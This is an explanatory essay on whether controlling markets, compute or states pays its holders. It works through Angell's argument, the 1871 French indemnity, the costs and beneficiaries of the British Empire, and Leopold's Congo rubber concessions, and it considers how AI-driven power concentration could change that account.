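# Whether control of markets, computing power or states through AI enriches those who hold it

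## What counts as a gain from control

Economists and political scientists have long disagreed about whether gaining control over a market, a scarce resource or a country makes a group richer. The older debate is mostly about conquest and empire. A newer one is about artificial intelligence, because a few companies and governments control most of what is needed to build the strongest systems, and some researchers expect those systems to give their holders power over whole economies or states.

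One view is that control lets its holder take wealth. Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, studied twentieth-century occupations of industrial countries and concluded that ruthless invaders can exploit such countries by repressing opposition and compelling the population to collaborate. The opposing view is that modern wealth depends on cooperation and shrinks when seized. Angell (1909), in *The Great Illusion*, held that wealth rests on credit and contract, so confiscation ruins the conqueror too. He assumed economic interdependence, in which each side's income depends on the other's production, credit or trade.

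Ninety years later, Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, gave different reasons to doubt that conquest is profitable. Firms had spread production across many countries, relied more on alliances with other firms, and could invest abroad more easily, while the richest economies had come to depend on knowledge. An invader who captures one plant in a chain of suppliers may gain little if the others stop delivering. Brooks thought none of his arguments was decisive alone and applied them only to the most advanced countries.

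The two answers address slightly different questions. Liberman counts what an occupier gets out of a territory it already holds. He leaves out the costs of conquest and of retaliation by other states, and as Brooks points out, he grants that conquest typically does not pay once these are included. He used the narrower count because if occupation is profitable in itself, only deterrence and the expense of war can keep an aggressor from profiting. But working out whether control made its holders richer requires subtracting the costs he leaves out.

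### Markets, compute and states

A controller is the person, firm, group or government that decides how something is used, even if others own it. The managers of a company decide what it does while its shareholders collect the profit, and a general who runs a country owns hardly any of it.

Control of a market usually enriches its holder through higher prices. A firm that others cannot easily replace can charge more than it needs to stay in business. The excess is called rent, which is income above what is needed to keep a resource in use, earned because others cannot supply it. If an oil well is worth running at $20 a barrel and the oil sells for $70, $50 of the price of each barrel is rent.

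Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that trains and runs AI systems. A few companies control most of it. Stead and Hobbs (2026) report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. A holder of compute can rent it out, use it, or keep it from rivals. Withholding it earns no money by itself and forgoes whatever rivals would have paid.

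Control of a state allows more direct methods, such as taxes, seizures and forced sales. These methods and price-setting by a firm that controls a market are forms of extraction, which means moving income or property from the controlled to the controller. The types of control also interact. A government can tax the company that dominates a market, and Stead and Hobbs describe the reverse case, in which a company dictates terms to a government that cannot do without its AI infrastructure.

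Whether control brings a gain also depends on whether the claim is about a small group, the owners of a firm or a whole country. If a monopolist overcharges its customers by 10, its owners are 10 richer. If the customers live in the same country as the owners, the country has gained nothing, and has probably lost a little because some people will have stopped buying. If the customers are all foreigners, the country is richer too.

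### The account

A material gain is extra income or wealth compared with what the same people would have had without control. "Compared with" is the important part. Britain in 1900 was richer than Britain in 1800, but that alone is no evidence that the empire enriched it. The sum to work out is:

net gain = value taken − value destroyed − cost of winning − cost of holding − trade lost

- Value taken is everything within the controller's reach, before any damage.
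- Value destroyed is the part of it that the taking ruins: bombed factories, skilled people who emigrate, customers who leave.
- The cost of winning covers soldiers and weapons in a war. For a company it covers the losses it runs while it tries to outlast its competitors. It includes opportunity cost, meaning what the people and equipment would have produced in their best other use.
- The cost of holding covers garrisons, police and subsidies, or, for a company, the spending that keeps rivals from catching up.
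- Trade lost is the income that the controllers used to get, or would have got, from dealing with the people they now control and with anyone who cuts them off in response.

The calculation includes the suffering of the people controlled only where it reduces the controller's gain. A monstrous conquest can therefore be profitable, and a positive result doesn't show whether the world is better off.

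### Who receives and who pays

A country rarely decides as one person, so we also need to know what share of the takings the controllers themselves receive and what share of the costs they bear. In an invented example, a country conquers a province that holds property worth 40. The fighting destroys 10 of it, leaving takings of 30 for the victors. They lose 5 in trade, spend 10 on winning and spend 8 on holding the province, so their costs total 23 and the country gains 7. The controllers, say a ruler and his circle, receive 12 of the takings and bear a tenth of the costs.

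| | Whole country | Controllers | Everyone else at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takings | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Trade lost | −5 | −0.5 | −4.5 |
| Cost of winning | −10 | −1 | −9 |
| Cost of holding | −8 | −0.8 | −7.2 |
| Net gain | 7 | 9.7 | −2.7 |

The controllers gain more than the country does as a whole, and their compatriots lose the difference. The controllers would still gain even if costs were high enough to make the venture ruinous for the country. They receive 12 and pay a tenth of the costs, so they break even only when total costs reach 120, at which point the country as a whole loses 90.

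Critics on both the left and the right have long made this complaint about empires. A book on colonialism from the Institute of Economic Affairs (2024), a British free-market think tank, opens with the Marxist Michael Parenti, who wrote that the people who benefit from an empire are not the ones who pay for it, and the libertarian economist Deirdre McCloskey, who called imperialism "economically stupid". Both can be right about the same empire, since Parenti is talking about the middle column of the table and McCloskey about the first.

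Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political Bias and War*, built a formal model on this mismatch. They define a leader's political bias, B, as the leader's share of the gains from a war divided by the leader's share of what is at risk. In the example above it is 40% over 10%, or 4. In their model a war costs each country a fraction C of its wealth, and the winner also takes a fraction G of the loser's. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the two countries' combined wealth, then a leader wants war only when

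(B − 1) × G × (enemy's wealth ÷ combined wealth) > C

When the bias B equals 1, a leader's stakes match the country's and the left side is zero, so the leader never wants to fight. If two countries are equally rich, G is 20% and C is 10%, B has to exceed 2 for a leader to want to fight.

That result depends on the link between wealth and victory. When Jackson and Morelli instead give each side an even chance whatever its wealth, an unbiased country can want war if it is poor enough relative to its target. With the same G and C, the target has to be more than twice as rich. The model therefore does not prove that only self-serving rulers find conquest attractive.

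The model also covers control by threat. If both leaders are unbiased and can bind themselves to keep the peace, there is always some payment that both prefer to war. The side that receives it gains wealth without fighting. Jackson and Morelli find that a country may even benefit from choosing a somewhat biased leader, because such a leader is better at extracting payments from others. Too much bias, however, leads to wars the country did not want.

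The risk of failure also reduces the expected gain. Suppose the invaders in the table had only a 70% chance of success. Their expected takings would fall from 30 to 21, and the expected cost of holding would fall from 8 to 5.6. They would still spend 10 on fighting and lose 5 of trade whether or not they won. The country's expected net gain would therefore fall from 7 to 0.4.

### Why buying is the right comparison

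People who want something another person has can usually offer to pay for it. Suppose a neighbour has dug a heap of ore worth 60 to him, and a manufacturer could make 100 out of it. At a price of 80, each is better off by 20. These gains from trade exist because the two parties value the same thing differently, and neither has to lose for the other to gain.

If the manufacturer seizes the ore instead, the raid costs 25 and spoils ore worth 15, and guarding the rest costs 10. That leaves the manufacturer with 50. The gain from seizing the ore is only 30, because buying it would have brought in 20. If the neighbour had hired guards and the raid had cost 60, the manufacturer would have kept 15, which is still a profit but 5 less than buying would have brought in.

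Seizing something instead of buying it saves at most its price. Seizure therefore beats purchase only when the damage, the fighting, the guarding and any other lost business together cost less than the seller was asking. Rents attract force because a customer has more to save by seizing when the seller charges several times what it needs to stay in business than when it charges barely enough. If the seller refuses to sell at all, seizure has to be compared with using a substitute or going without.

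The price itself can be the product of a threat, of course. A "purchase" from someone who dare not refuse belongs with extraction.

### Larger shares, and power for its own sake

Governments often care more about their wealth relative to a rival's than about how rich they are. A relative gain is an increase in one's share of the combined total, even if one's own income does not rise. If two countries each have an income of 100, and one blocks trade in a way that costs it 5 and the other 30, it ends up with 95 out of 165. Its share has risen from 50% to nearly 58%. A defence ministry might be pleased with that, but it is still a material loss because the country's own income has fallen.

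A single company with a tenth of the world's income would be something new. In *Extreme power concentration*, an introduction to the subject, Hadshar (2025) notes that no country currently earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%.

Power is harder to classify. Stead and Hobbs, borrowing from the sociologist Max Weber, define it as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even when others resist. Many people want power for its own sake, and Jackson and Morelli, who aim to explain why wars start, reasonably allow a leader's personal recognition or power to count among the gains from war. Counting them here would undermine an inquiry into whether control makes people richer, because a ruler who bankrupted himself for glory would still count as having gained. It is safer to exclude power itself and count any income it later brings.

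### Why AI reopens the question

People who hold control have always needed others. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) observe that even dictators rely on a coalition of supporters, who can desert them, to run the state and put down uprisings. AI that follows the ruler's commands could take over those jobs. Stead and Hobbs extend the point to companies, whose leaders depend on boards and senior executives. They also apply it to ordinary people, who have kept a stake in their societies partly because others needed them as workers, soldiers and officials.

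The extreme case is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do. (MacAskill and Moorhouse use a narrower definition, limited to non-physical tasks.) Its arrival could change several entries in the account at once. Holding control costs less when the police are machines. Less value is lost in taking control when production no longer depends on workers who can strike or flee. *AGI and war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that value would shift from humans, who are now the most valuable things in an economy and very hard to steal, to property, which is easy to steal. A ruler who needs fewer supporters also shares the takings with fewer people, which raises the controllers' portion even if the total stays the same.

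AI can also reduce the gain from control. In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke expects that replacing soldiers with machines will make fighting cheaper and therefore more frequent, but also less decisive, so a victor might have to bear the cost of winning several times. The machines cost money, and rivals can buy them too. If AI makes everyone's economy far more productive, the gains from trade also grow, so a seizure that breaks off trade forfeits more.

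Researchers disagree about how far past experience is a guide to any of this. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, thinks the effects could be unlike those of earlier automation, because AI takes over cognitive tasks, spreads globally, has uses in almost every industry and matters to national security. He counts a world of great abundance and freedom among the possible results.

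## Norman Angell's argument and the French indemnity of 1871

Angell argued against people who thought a country's prosperity depended on its armed strength. Britain and Germany were racing to build battleships, and the English writer Frederic Harrison had warned that a successful invasion would ruin British trade and leave forty million people without food. Angell published his reply as a pamphlet in 1909 and as a full book in 1910. By 1913 it was on sale in a dozen countries outside the United States.

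Angell argued "not that war is impossible, but that it is futile", although many people remember him as announcing, just before the First World War, that war had become impossible. He thought that governments armed because each expected others to profit from attacking it, and that the danger would last as long as people believed in the profit. He doubted that Holland could stay independent if Germany seriously threatened it. Evidence that a victor came out richer would therefore count against his argument, but the outbreak of war in 1914 does not.

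Angell accepted that conquest had sometimes enriched the conqueror. Roman conquerors took slaves, medieval ones took gold and land, and countries that claimed newly discovered territory settled their growing populations there. His argument applied to rival industrial nations whose land was already fully settled.

### The premises

Annexed land stays the property of the people who live on it. Germany annexed Alsace-Lorraine from France in 1871, but according to Angell no individual German received a mark's worth of property there. A country that gains a province adds to its wealth, he wrote, but also to the number of people who own it. Londoners would be no richer if London annexed the county of Hertford. He added that modern governments spend the taxes they raise in a territory on that territory.

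Angell argued that confiscation would ruin the conqueror too, because banks in different countries depend on one another's credit. If a German army emptied the vaults of the Bank of England, every other British bank would stop paying out, since they all rely on it. Bills payable in London, which traders hold across the world, would become worthless, including those held by Germans. Interest rates would jump, share prices would collapse, and the German general would lose his own bank balance.

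Angell also imagined the reverse case, in which Britain seizes the port of Hamburg. The city's bonds and the shares of its companies become worthless. German banks and insurers that hold them fail, and because they owe money to London, British banks are soon in trouble too. The British government cannot borrow cheaply to repair the docks or find a buyer for them until it returns the titles to the original owners. In both cases, the victor's own financiers press their government to stop.

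A country can trade with a territory without owning it. Canada was part of the British Empire, yet a Canadian businessman told the *Daily Mail* that his company's European orders went mostly to France, Germany and Switzerland. Customers buy from whoever makes the best offer, regardless of the navy the seller's country has. Conquest would not remove competitors either. If Germany annexed Holland, Dutch merchants would still compete with German ones, but from inside the German customs border.

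Finally, the citizens of small states were as well off as those of great powers. Angell's favourite evidence was the price of government bonds. Dividing a bond's fixed annual payment by its price gives the return that a buyer accepted:

| Government | Annual payment | Price | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 3 | 96 | 3.1% |
| Germany | 3 | 82 | 3.7% |
| Norway | 3.5 | 102 | 3.4% |
| Russia | 3.5 | 81 | 4.3% |

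Investors accepted a lower return on the government bonds of weak Belgium than on those of powerful Germany, so presumably they did not expect anyone to confiscate Belgian wealth. Critics attributed this confidence to the treaties that guaranteed small states' neutrality, but Angell replied that militarists could hardly rely on treaties they otherwise dismissed as scraps of paper.

This comparison is weaker evidence than Angell suggested. A bond's price depends on how much a government borrows and how likely it is to repay, and states without large armies had less to borrow for. More importantly, comparing Belgians with Germans cannot show whether Germans were richer or poorer than they would have been without their conquests. It does show that a people can prosper without military power, and Angell claimed little more than that in his more careful passages.

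### Five billion francs

An indemnity is a sum that the loser of a war pays to the winner. Angell held that exacting a large one had become a very bad bargain, so the payment Germany imposed on France after the war of 1870–71 was the obvious case to raise against him. He addressed it directly and called the war the most successful on record from the money point of view.

The German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, proposed an indemnity of six billion francs. Adolphe Thiers, the head of the French government, negotiated this down to five, as Constanty recounts in *Le prix à payer pour libérer le territoire*. Bismarck wanted to cover his costs and to weaken France before a probable next war. German troops stayed in eastern France and withdrew in stages as the money arrived. France made the last payment in September 1873, several months early.

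Devereux and Smith (2005), in *Transfer Problem Dynamics*, put the indemnity at 22% of France's annual output and about two and a half times the government's annual budget. Hinrichsen (2023), in *Franco-Prussian War Indemnities*, puts it at 25% of output. German reparations in the 1920s, which are much better known, came to about 2.5% of German output.

France borrowed the money from the public. In 1871 the government sold bonds paying 5 francs a year for 82.5 francs each, a return of just over 6%, and in 1872 it sold more at 84.5 francs. After Waterloo, bonds with the same annual payment had sold for only 57.5 francs. Buyers applied for more than twice the amount on offer in the first sale and more than thirteen times the amount in the second. Constanty attributes much of this demand to speculators, who had to put down only a small deposit and hoped to resell at a profit.

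French taxpayers bore the cost for decades. Interest on the debt came to about 350 million francs a year, or 1.75% of national income, and the government raised taxes on tobacco, sugar, wine, imports and legal documents to service it.

### How one country pays another

The treaty required France to pay Germany in gold, silver, certain foreign banknotes or bills of exchange (written orders to pay a sum at a named place on a named date), so raising francs at home was not enough. A country can earn foreign money by exporting more than it imports. It can also borrow abroad or sell foreign investments, but then it owes interest or loses the income from those investments. Economists use the term "transfer problem" for the difficulty of turning money raised at home into a payment abroad, and for the effects of doing so.

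The payer may lose more than the sum it hands over. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1929, in a dispute about German reparations, that a paying country has to cut its prices to sell the extra exports. The Swedish economist Bertil Ohlin objected that the recipients have more to spend and will buy some of the payer's goods. Paul Samuelson showed in 1952 that, in a simple world of two countries and two goods, the payer's export prices fall relative to its import prices, as Keynes predicted, if its people spend a larger part of each extra franc on their own export good than the recipients do.

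Suppose the French spend 60 of every extra 100 francs on French goods and the Germans spend 10. Moving 100 francs from France to Germany cuts French demand for French goods by 60 francs and raises German demand for them by 10. Total demand for French goods falls by 50 francs, so their price drops until someone buys the surplus.

France found an easier way to pay than exporting five billion francs' worth of goods in three years. The economist Frank Taussig describes in *International Trade* how French investors sold their Italian, Austrian, Spanish, Turkish and American securities and bought the new French bonds. The government used the proceeds to buy at least 120,000 bills of exchange, which made up 4,248 million francs of the payment. Gold and silver coin made up only a little over 600 million.

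Devereux and Smith tried to separate the indemnity's effects from those of the war. They built a model of France trading with the rest of the world and added the payments, which came to 7%, 9% and 11% of French output in 1871, 1872 and 1873. In the model, the price of imports relative to exports rose by about 6%, similar to the actual rise. France's trade balance rose by about 3% of output, so most of the money came at first from selling assets and borrowing.

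In the same model, the indemnity alone would have cut French consumption by about 3%. Consumption in 1871 was 11% below trend, but France also went through the end of the siege of Paris, the revolt of the Paris Commune and the loss of two regions that year. Devereux and Smith attribute most of the fall to a drop in productivity. However, they had no direct data on employment, and their productivity estimate moves almost in step with output, so they explain trade more convincingly than they explain the fall in output.

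Hinrichsen thinks France might have paid even without German soldiers on its soil, because a default would have cost it more than repayment. This is a problem for Angell, who expected anyone who took wealth by force to be harmed through international credit. Instead, international lenders advanced the money for Germany, and France's wish to keep its good name as a borrower helped to ensure that Germany was paid.

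### The German boom and the crash of 1873

Angell argued that the money did Germany no good. Gold flowed in and prices rose, so German manufacturers had higher costs than their French competitors and lost sales even at home. Investors put large sums into new companies, many of them worthless, and in 1873 the market crashed. Between 1872 and 1877, deposits in German state savings banks fell by about a fifth, while French deposits rose by about a fifth. In 1879 Bismarck told the Reichstag that Germany was slowly bleeding to death.

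French economists also tended at first to think that the indemnity had hurt Germany, as The Spectator (1914) recalled, and a rumour went round that Germany was thinking of giving it back.

Germany's use of the money lends this some support. The government kept gold worth 150 million francs locked in the fortress of Spandau for some forty years, and Taussig judges in *International Trade* that it never served much purpose. The government used much more to put the currency on a gold basis. It also paid off the debts of the German states, and the former lenders looked for new investments, partly in the new companies and partly abroad. Another 4 million thalers went to victorious generals, according to German History in Documents and Images, a collection of historical sources. That was only 15 million francs at the treaty's exchange rate, or 0.3% of the indemnity, but it annoyed Germans who thought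 of the men who had done the fighting.

Later research casts doubt on the idea that the indemnity caused the crash. Devereux and Smith report that H. H. O'Farrell argued in 1913 that the slump was worldwide. They also report that Robert Eagly, using output figures for industries such as coal and iron, found in 1967 that the slump was slightly milder in Germany than in France. In 1870 Germany had also relaxed its rules for setting up companies, which may explain the stock market boom.

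Devereux and Smith also test whether the indemnity caused the German boom. People who receive a large gift should consume more, but the share of German output that went to consumption fell by 4 to 5 percentage points in the early 1870s while investment rose. They tentatively conclude that rising productivity caused the boom, since the German figures are poor. The indemnity may still have contributed, because lenders who got their money back and bought shares would have raised investment rather than consumption.

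A crash would not show that Germany was worse off for having received five billion francs. Interest rates were lower in Paris than in Berlin after the war, but this doesn't support Angell's argument either, because France had been earning more abroad than it spent there for years before 1870, so its savers already had plenty to lend.

### Whether Germany came out ahead

The British statistician Robert Giffen calculated in 1872 that Germany, which received an indemnity worth about $1 billion, had made a net gain of $870 million from the war. Angell replied that Giffen could not have known what came next. France enlarged its army. Germany responded with at least 100,000 extra soldiers, and keeping them for forty years cost at least another $1 billion, which Angell said wiped out the profit.

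The $1 billion expense exceeds Giffen's figure for the gain only if a dollar spent in 1910 counts the same as a dollar received in 1873. Spread evenly over forty years, $1 billion is $25 million a year. At 4% interest, roughly what Angell says Germany paid on its loans, a fund of about $495 million in 1873 would have covered the whole expense and left some $375 million of the gain. The remainder is larger if Germany would have kept some of those soldiers anyway, and smaller if German exporters lost a lot of business because of the war, as Angell asserts without giving a figure. His claim that the cost of winning and guarding an indemnity must always exceed its value does not follow from these numbers.

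Angell had a better case on Alsace-Lorraine. A critic in the *Daily Mail* valued the territory at $330 million and thought it gave Germany $40 million a year in tax. Angell pointed out that it contributed only $5.6 million a year to the imperial treasury, the same per head as Prussia, and maintained that it cost Germany many millions more than that. If he was right about the costs, which he did not itemise, the annexation lost the treasury money.

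Germany took over the railways of Alsace-Lorraine and paid for them by deducting 325 million francs from the indemnity France owed, and France compensated the shareholders. The owners got their money, as Angell would have predicted, but Germany had paid with part of a sum it had exacted by force.

The other asset was iron. Angell credits some of Germany's industrial growth to the Thomas-Gilchrist process, which made it possible to use iron ore rich in phosphorus. Large deposits of that ore lay in the annexed part of Lorraine. But German steelmakers could have bought the ore from French mines, so by owning it Germany gained at most the rent that French owners would have charged.

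### Taxing the owners instead of robbing them

A conqueror can leave every farm and factory with its owner and still take part of the income. Imagine a province that produces 100 a year and pays 20 in tax, all of it spent on local schools, courts and roads. A new ruler raises the tax rate to 30%. People work a little less, so output falls to 95 and the tax brings in 28.5. After paying for the same local services, the ruler has 8.5 left, and if a garrison costs 5, he gains 3.5 a year. Because owners keep their property, the conquest need not cause a run on the banks.

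Angell imagined German masters who held the British to a slave's diet and took the rest of their earnings. He argued that there would be nothing to take, because British dividends come from British customers, who could no longer spend. He partly anticipated the objection that the masters could spend the money themselves. He conceded that it would be sound if politicians could steer an economy as easily as people suppose, but replied that the enriched Germans might buy French champagne and Cuban cigars instead of German machinery. A particular German machine maker might well suffer, but the Germans drinking champagne at British expense would still be better off.

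Income from natural resources is even easier to redirect. When a state owns a mine or an oil field, whoever controls the state collects the rent, and the resource keeps its value after the previous government flees. Angell's account of wealth as a network of contracts therefore applies far better to banks than to mines.

The 1871 indemnity is the clearest counterexample to Angell's statement that a modern government has no way of drawing wealth from one territory and distributing it at a profit in another. The French state taxed French wine and sugar to help pay it, and German states used the money to pay off their debts. The indemnity doesn't show whether an occupier can extract wealth year after year from a population that hates it, but Liberman's studies of twentieth-century occupations address that question.

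Angell's premise about ownership describes what Germany did in 1871 reasonably well, but it does not show that conquest cannot be profitable, because a ruler can tax what it does not own. His premise about credit still holds for bank reserves, shares and other assets whose value depends on people expecting contracts to be honoured, but only if rulers listen to bankers or share in their losses.

Angell's argument about trade has held up best. A country that can buy wheat and sell machinery on the same terms as everyone else gains little by owning the wheat fields. He could largely take such terms for granted because British ports had been open to foreign goods for sixty years. Ownership is worth more than he allowed when a supplier can shut others out or set its own price.

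## The British Empire: who received the gains and who paid

In the late nineteenth century Britain ruled the largest empire in the world. But its merchants could buy American cotton as easily as Indian tea, so it isn't obvious what Britain gained by owning India. The English economist John Hobson thought most British people gained very little from it. In *Imperialism: A Study* (1902), he claimed that the empire served investors, who relied on public money and armies to protect what they owned abroad.

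Hobson traced this to inequality. According to *Inequality, Foreign Investment and Imperialism* (2017), he argued that demand in England stayed weak because the poorer and middle classes could not afford to buy enough. The rich had savings they could not invest profitably at home, so they sent the money overseas and then wanted their government to protect it.

Lance Davis and Robert Huttenback tested this argument against company and government records in *Mammon and the Pursuit of Empire* (1986). They found good evidence that the people who profited from the empire were different from the people who paid for it, but much weaker evidence that investors needed colonies to earn a good return.

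### What investors earned

Davis and Huttenback calculated rates of profit for 482 British-owned firms, some operating at home, some in the empire and some in foreign countries. Balachandran (1990), in *Imperialism*, a review of the book, summarises the results:

| Period | Profits of firms in the empire |
|---|---|
| Until the early 1880s | Higher than at home or in foreign countries, in most sectors |
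| Early 1880s to early 1900s | Lower than at home or in foreign countries |
| Last decade of the study, which ends in 1912 | Slightly higher than at home |

Only a third to two-fifths of Britain's overseas investment went to the empire. Colonies that Britain governed directly, such as India, received about a tenth of the total, and the rest of the empire's share went to self-governing colonies such as Canada and Australia. Davis and Huttenback concluded that if investors had sent that tenth elsewhere, their returns would hardly have changed. This counts against Hobson's argument, because it means the rich could have invested their savings without the conquered territories.

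Profit rates are an imperfect measure of what investors earned. Suppose shareholders put 100 into a mining company and it makes 15 a year. The company's rate of profit is 15%, but someone who later buys all the shares for 300 earns only 5%. The original shareholders collected most of the gain when they sold. In *The British Empire, 1870-1914* (1993), the economic historian Avner Offer criticised how Davis and Huttenback derived investors' returns from company accounts.

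### What the empire cost the British

Defence was the largest expense. According to Davis and Huttenback, imperial defence cost each British resident just over £1 a year, and the total equalled about a fifth of the country's savings. They assumed that without an empire Britain would have spent only as much per head as France and Germany, saving each resident £0.63 a year, or about £3 for a family of five. Most colonies spent less on defence than comparable independent countries did.

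The colonies also borrowed cheaply. The British government guaranteed some of their bonds, and the law allowed trustees, who had to invest other people's money cautiously, to buy colonial securities. Davis and Huttenback estimated that the lower interest saved the self-governing colonies about 10% of their tax bill and the dependent ones about 5%. They argued that British taxpayers bore part of the cost, because the extra safe bonds competed with their government's own borrowing. This argument is less reliable than the defence figures because it depends on investors having kept "safe" and "risky" securities in two separate markets.

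Britain also helped more directly by subsidising shipping, railways, undersea cables and drains. The Crown Agents, an official body, bought goods and arranged loans for colonial governments, and was a large enough customer to get better terms from British suppliers and lenders. Davis and Huttenback put the empire's total cost at £0.71 per British resident a year for defence and subsidies, or £0.95 including the interest and the Crown Agents' work. The self-governing colonies benefited more than India.

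### Who owned the shares

To find out who collected the profits, Davis and Huttenback examined the shareholder registers of 260 companies listed in London, 126 of which operated in the empire. Aristocrats, gentlemen, other members of the elite and London businessmen had the strongest preference for empire shares. Manufacturers and merchants outside London were less keen. Investors in London, the surrounding counties, Scotland and the rural east of England favoured the empire more than those in the north of England.

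Davis and Huttenback compared the taxes each class paid with the imperial subsidies it received. The middle classes paid a disproportionate share of the taxes, while the elites received more in subsidies than they paid. In effect, the empire moved income from the middle classes to the upper classes, much as Hobson had claimed.

The elites, however, gained less than their imperial dividends. A shareholder who earned 5% in Burma and could have earned 5% in Birmingham gained nothing from being able to invest in Burma. He did gain from having his existing investment protected, mostly at other people's expense. But share registers do not record the salaries of army officers and colonial officials, who may have earned more than they could have at home.

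There is also little evidence that investors steered policy, though they could have profited from it without doing so. Davis and Huttenback found that government spending to support business did not favour investors in the empire. They also looked for a link between MPs' financial interests and their votes on imperial questions, but Balachandran thinks they found nothing worth dwelling on.

### The dispute over the total

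Patrick O'Brien (1988), in *The Costs and Benefits of British Imperialism 1846–1914*, concluded that the empire had not benefited the majority of British people. Defence and other imperial commitments were a heavy burden on the economy, shared unequally among British taxpayers and between Britain and its colonies. He argued that this spending was neither necessary nor sufficient for British growth, and called the empire a costly alternative to social reform and structural change in the domestic economy.

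Britain would not necessarily have been richer without an empire, because an economy can grow well without a source of income and still be a little poorer for losing it. *Imperialism is not the foundation of economic growth*, from the Institute of Economic Affairs, reports O'Brien's estimate that in an earlier period, the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, profits from Britain's trade with the periphery (poorer regions overseas) could have paid for around 15% of its domestic investment. Much of that trade would have gone on without conquest, so control itself must have contributed less.

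Offer disagreed with Davis and Huttenback about defence. He found that British defence costs compared well with those of France and Germany, the two countries they had used as their standard. Budget figures can understate French and German costs, because those countries conscripted most of their soldiers while Britain hired volunteers. If a conscript is paid 10 a year and could have earned 40 in a factory, his service costs the country 40 but only 10 appears in the budget. If a Britain without colonies would have spent just as much on defence, the £0.63 saving disappears and the yearly cost of the empire falls from £0.95 to £0.32 a head.

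Offer also thought the unequal sharing of defence costs was normal for an alliance. A navy that keeps the sea lanes open protects every member, including those who contribute nothing. The member with the most to lose will pay for most of the ships anyway, and smaller members can rely on that. On this reading, Britain was buying protection mainly for itself. This affects how gains and costs were split between classes, as well as the total, because middle-class taxpayers who would otherwise have faced a German fleet got protection in return for their taxes.

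The First World War supports treating some of the spending as insurance. Davis and Huttenback's figures stop in 1912 and O'Brien's in 1914, just before India and the self-governing colonies sent large armies to fight on Britain's side and Canada shipped it wheat. Soldiers would have been harder to buy elsewhere than wheat. The value of this help is hard to estimate, partly because some of it might have come from friendly independent countries. The United States, which had left the empire in 1783, joined the war on Britain's side in 1917.

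Balachandran raises a broader version of the same difficulty. Working out whether Britain needed its empire for its own defence, or whether the colonies got Britain to pay for theirs, requires imagining how nineteenth-century Europe would have developed without the empire. He also complains that Davis and Huttenback say too little about how trade related to investment and about the money that flowed back to London. A loss for Britain need not mean a gain for the colonies, since both could have lost.

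O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura concluded that, under free trade, empires were "at best economically irrelevant" to the long-run growth of Europe as a whole. After 1914, when countries traded more within imperial blocs, they judged the benefits to be smaller than open trade would have brought. Their conclusion is consistent with Angell's argument about trade, but it doesn't show whether some people in those countries did very well.

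### Leopold's Congo

King Leopold II of Belgium personally owned the Congo Free State, founded in 1885, and did not have to share control of it with a parliament. He had promised the other European powers that traders of all nationalities could do business there. *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (Lowes and Montero, 2021) describes what he did with the colony.

King Leopold II of Belgium at first lost money on the Congo Free State. To keep his rights to the territory, he had to maintain officials and soldiers there, and by 1890 he had spent almost all of the fortune he inherited from his father. The historian Bas De Roo (2017) found that the Free State's taxes on trade and on its African subjects covered its spending only during a commodity boom.

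The rubber boom came when manufacturers began to make air-filled tyres. Rubber grew wild in the Congo's forests, and in 1891 and 1892 Leopold declared all the land and any raw materials on it the property of his state. He then gave private companies the sole right to collect rubber in certain areas. The state took 2% of the profits of the two largest rubber companies, Abir and Anversoise, and Leopold held a majority stake in both.

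The companies collected rubber as a tax. Their agents counted the men in each village and required each man to deliver about 4 kilos of dried rubber every two weeks. As the vines near the villages ran out, meeting the quota took men in one district around ten days out of every fourteen. Armed sentries, recruited from other regions so that they would be more willing to use violence, enforced the quotas. They took families hostage and whipped or killed men who fell short. Soldiers had to produce a severed human hand for every bullet they used, as proof that they had not wasted it. The companies imprisoned or killed chiefs who resisted and replaced them with more obedient ones.

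Lowes and Montero report that a kilo of rubber cost the companies about 1.35 francs. It sold for 6.20 francs in 1894 and over 10 in 1898. At the 1898 price, a man who met his quota for a year earned his company about 900 francs more than the rubber cost it. In one year, Abir's profit was more than twelve times the capital its founders had put in.

Estimates of what Leopold personally took from the Congo are rough. One from the period put the amount at no less than $20 million, or about 100 million francs, after allowing for the money he had advanced. In 1900 he gave the Belgian state a collection of castles, houses, farms and forests. More than 120 years later, the Belgian broadcaster BRF reported that the property was worth €231 million, but this figure does not show how much of it was bought with money from the Congo.

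By 1905 the companies had nearly exhausted the rubber in the upper Congo, and they left the following year amid growing outrage in Europe. Leopold would have lost some of his rubber income anyway, because plantations in Asia soon pushed the price down. Such competition gives a temporary monopolist a reason to take as much as possible quickly.

The Congolese suffered far greater losses. The historians Adam Hochschild and Jan Vansina estimate that about 10 million people, roughly half the population, died between 1880 and 1920. Many died of hunger and disease, because men who spent their days in the forest could not farm. The estimate covers the whole territory and includes some years outside Leopold's rule.

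### What economists measured a century later

Lowes and Montero studied whether the concessions still affect the people who live there. They compared villages just inside the old borders of Abir and Anversoise with villages just outside, because the Congo differs from other countries in too many ways for a comparison between countries to answer the question. The officials who drew the borders followed the edges of river basins and knew little about the interior, so villages on the two sides should have been similar before the companies arrived. Records of rainfall, terrain, disease and earlier population suggest that they were.

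Lowes and Montero used household surveys from 2007 and 2014 to study the former concessions, which had existed for only 14 years. They found that people just inside the concessions had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling than people just outside, in a region where the average was about five. Those inside were also about 26% less wealthy, judged by what their households owned, and shorter for their age.

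The river basins might have caused the difference, so Lowes and Montero repeated the comparison at the edges of other major basins in the country. Most showed smaller effects. They also found no sign that missionaries or the later Belgian government had neglected the concession areas. They could not measure how many people fled across the borders during the rubber years, but calculated that the most able people would have had to migrate at very high rates to explain the whole gap. People outside the borders had also lived under Leopold, so the comparison measures only the additional harm done inside the concessions.

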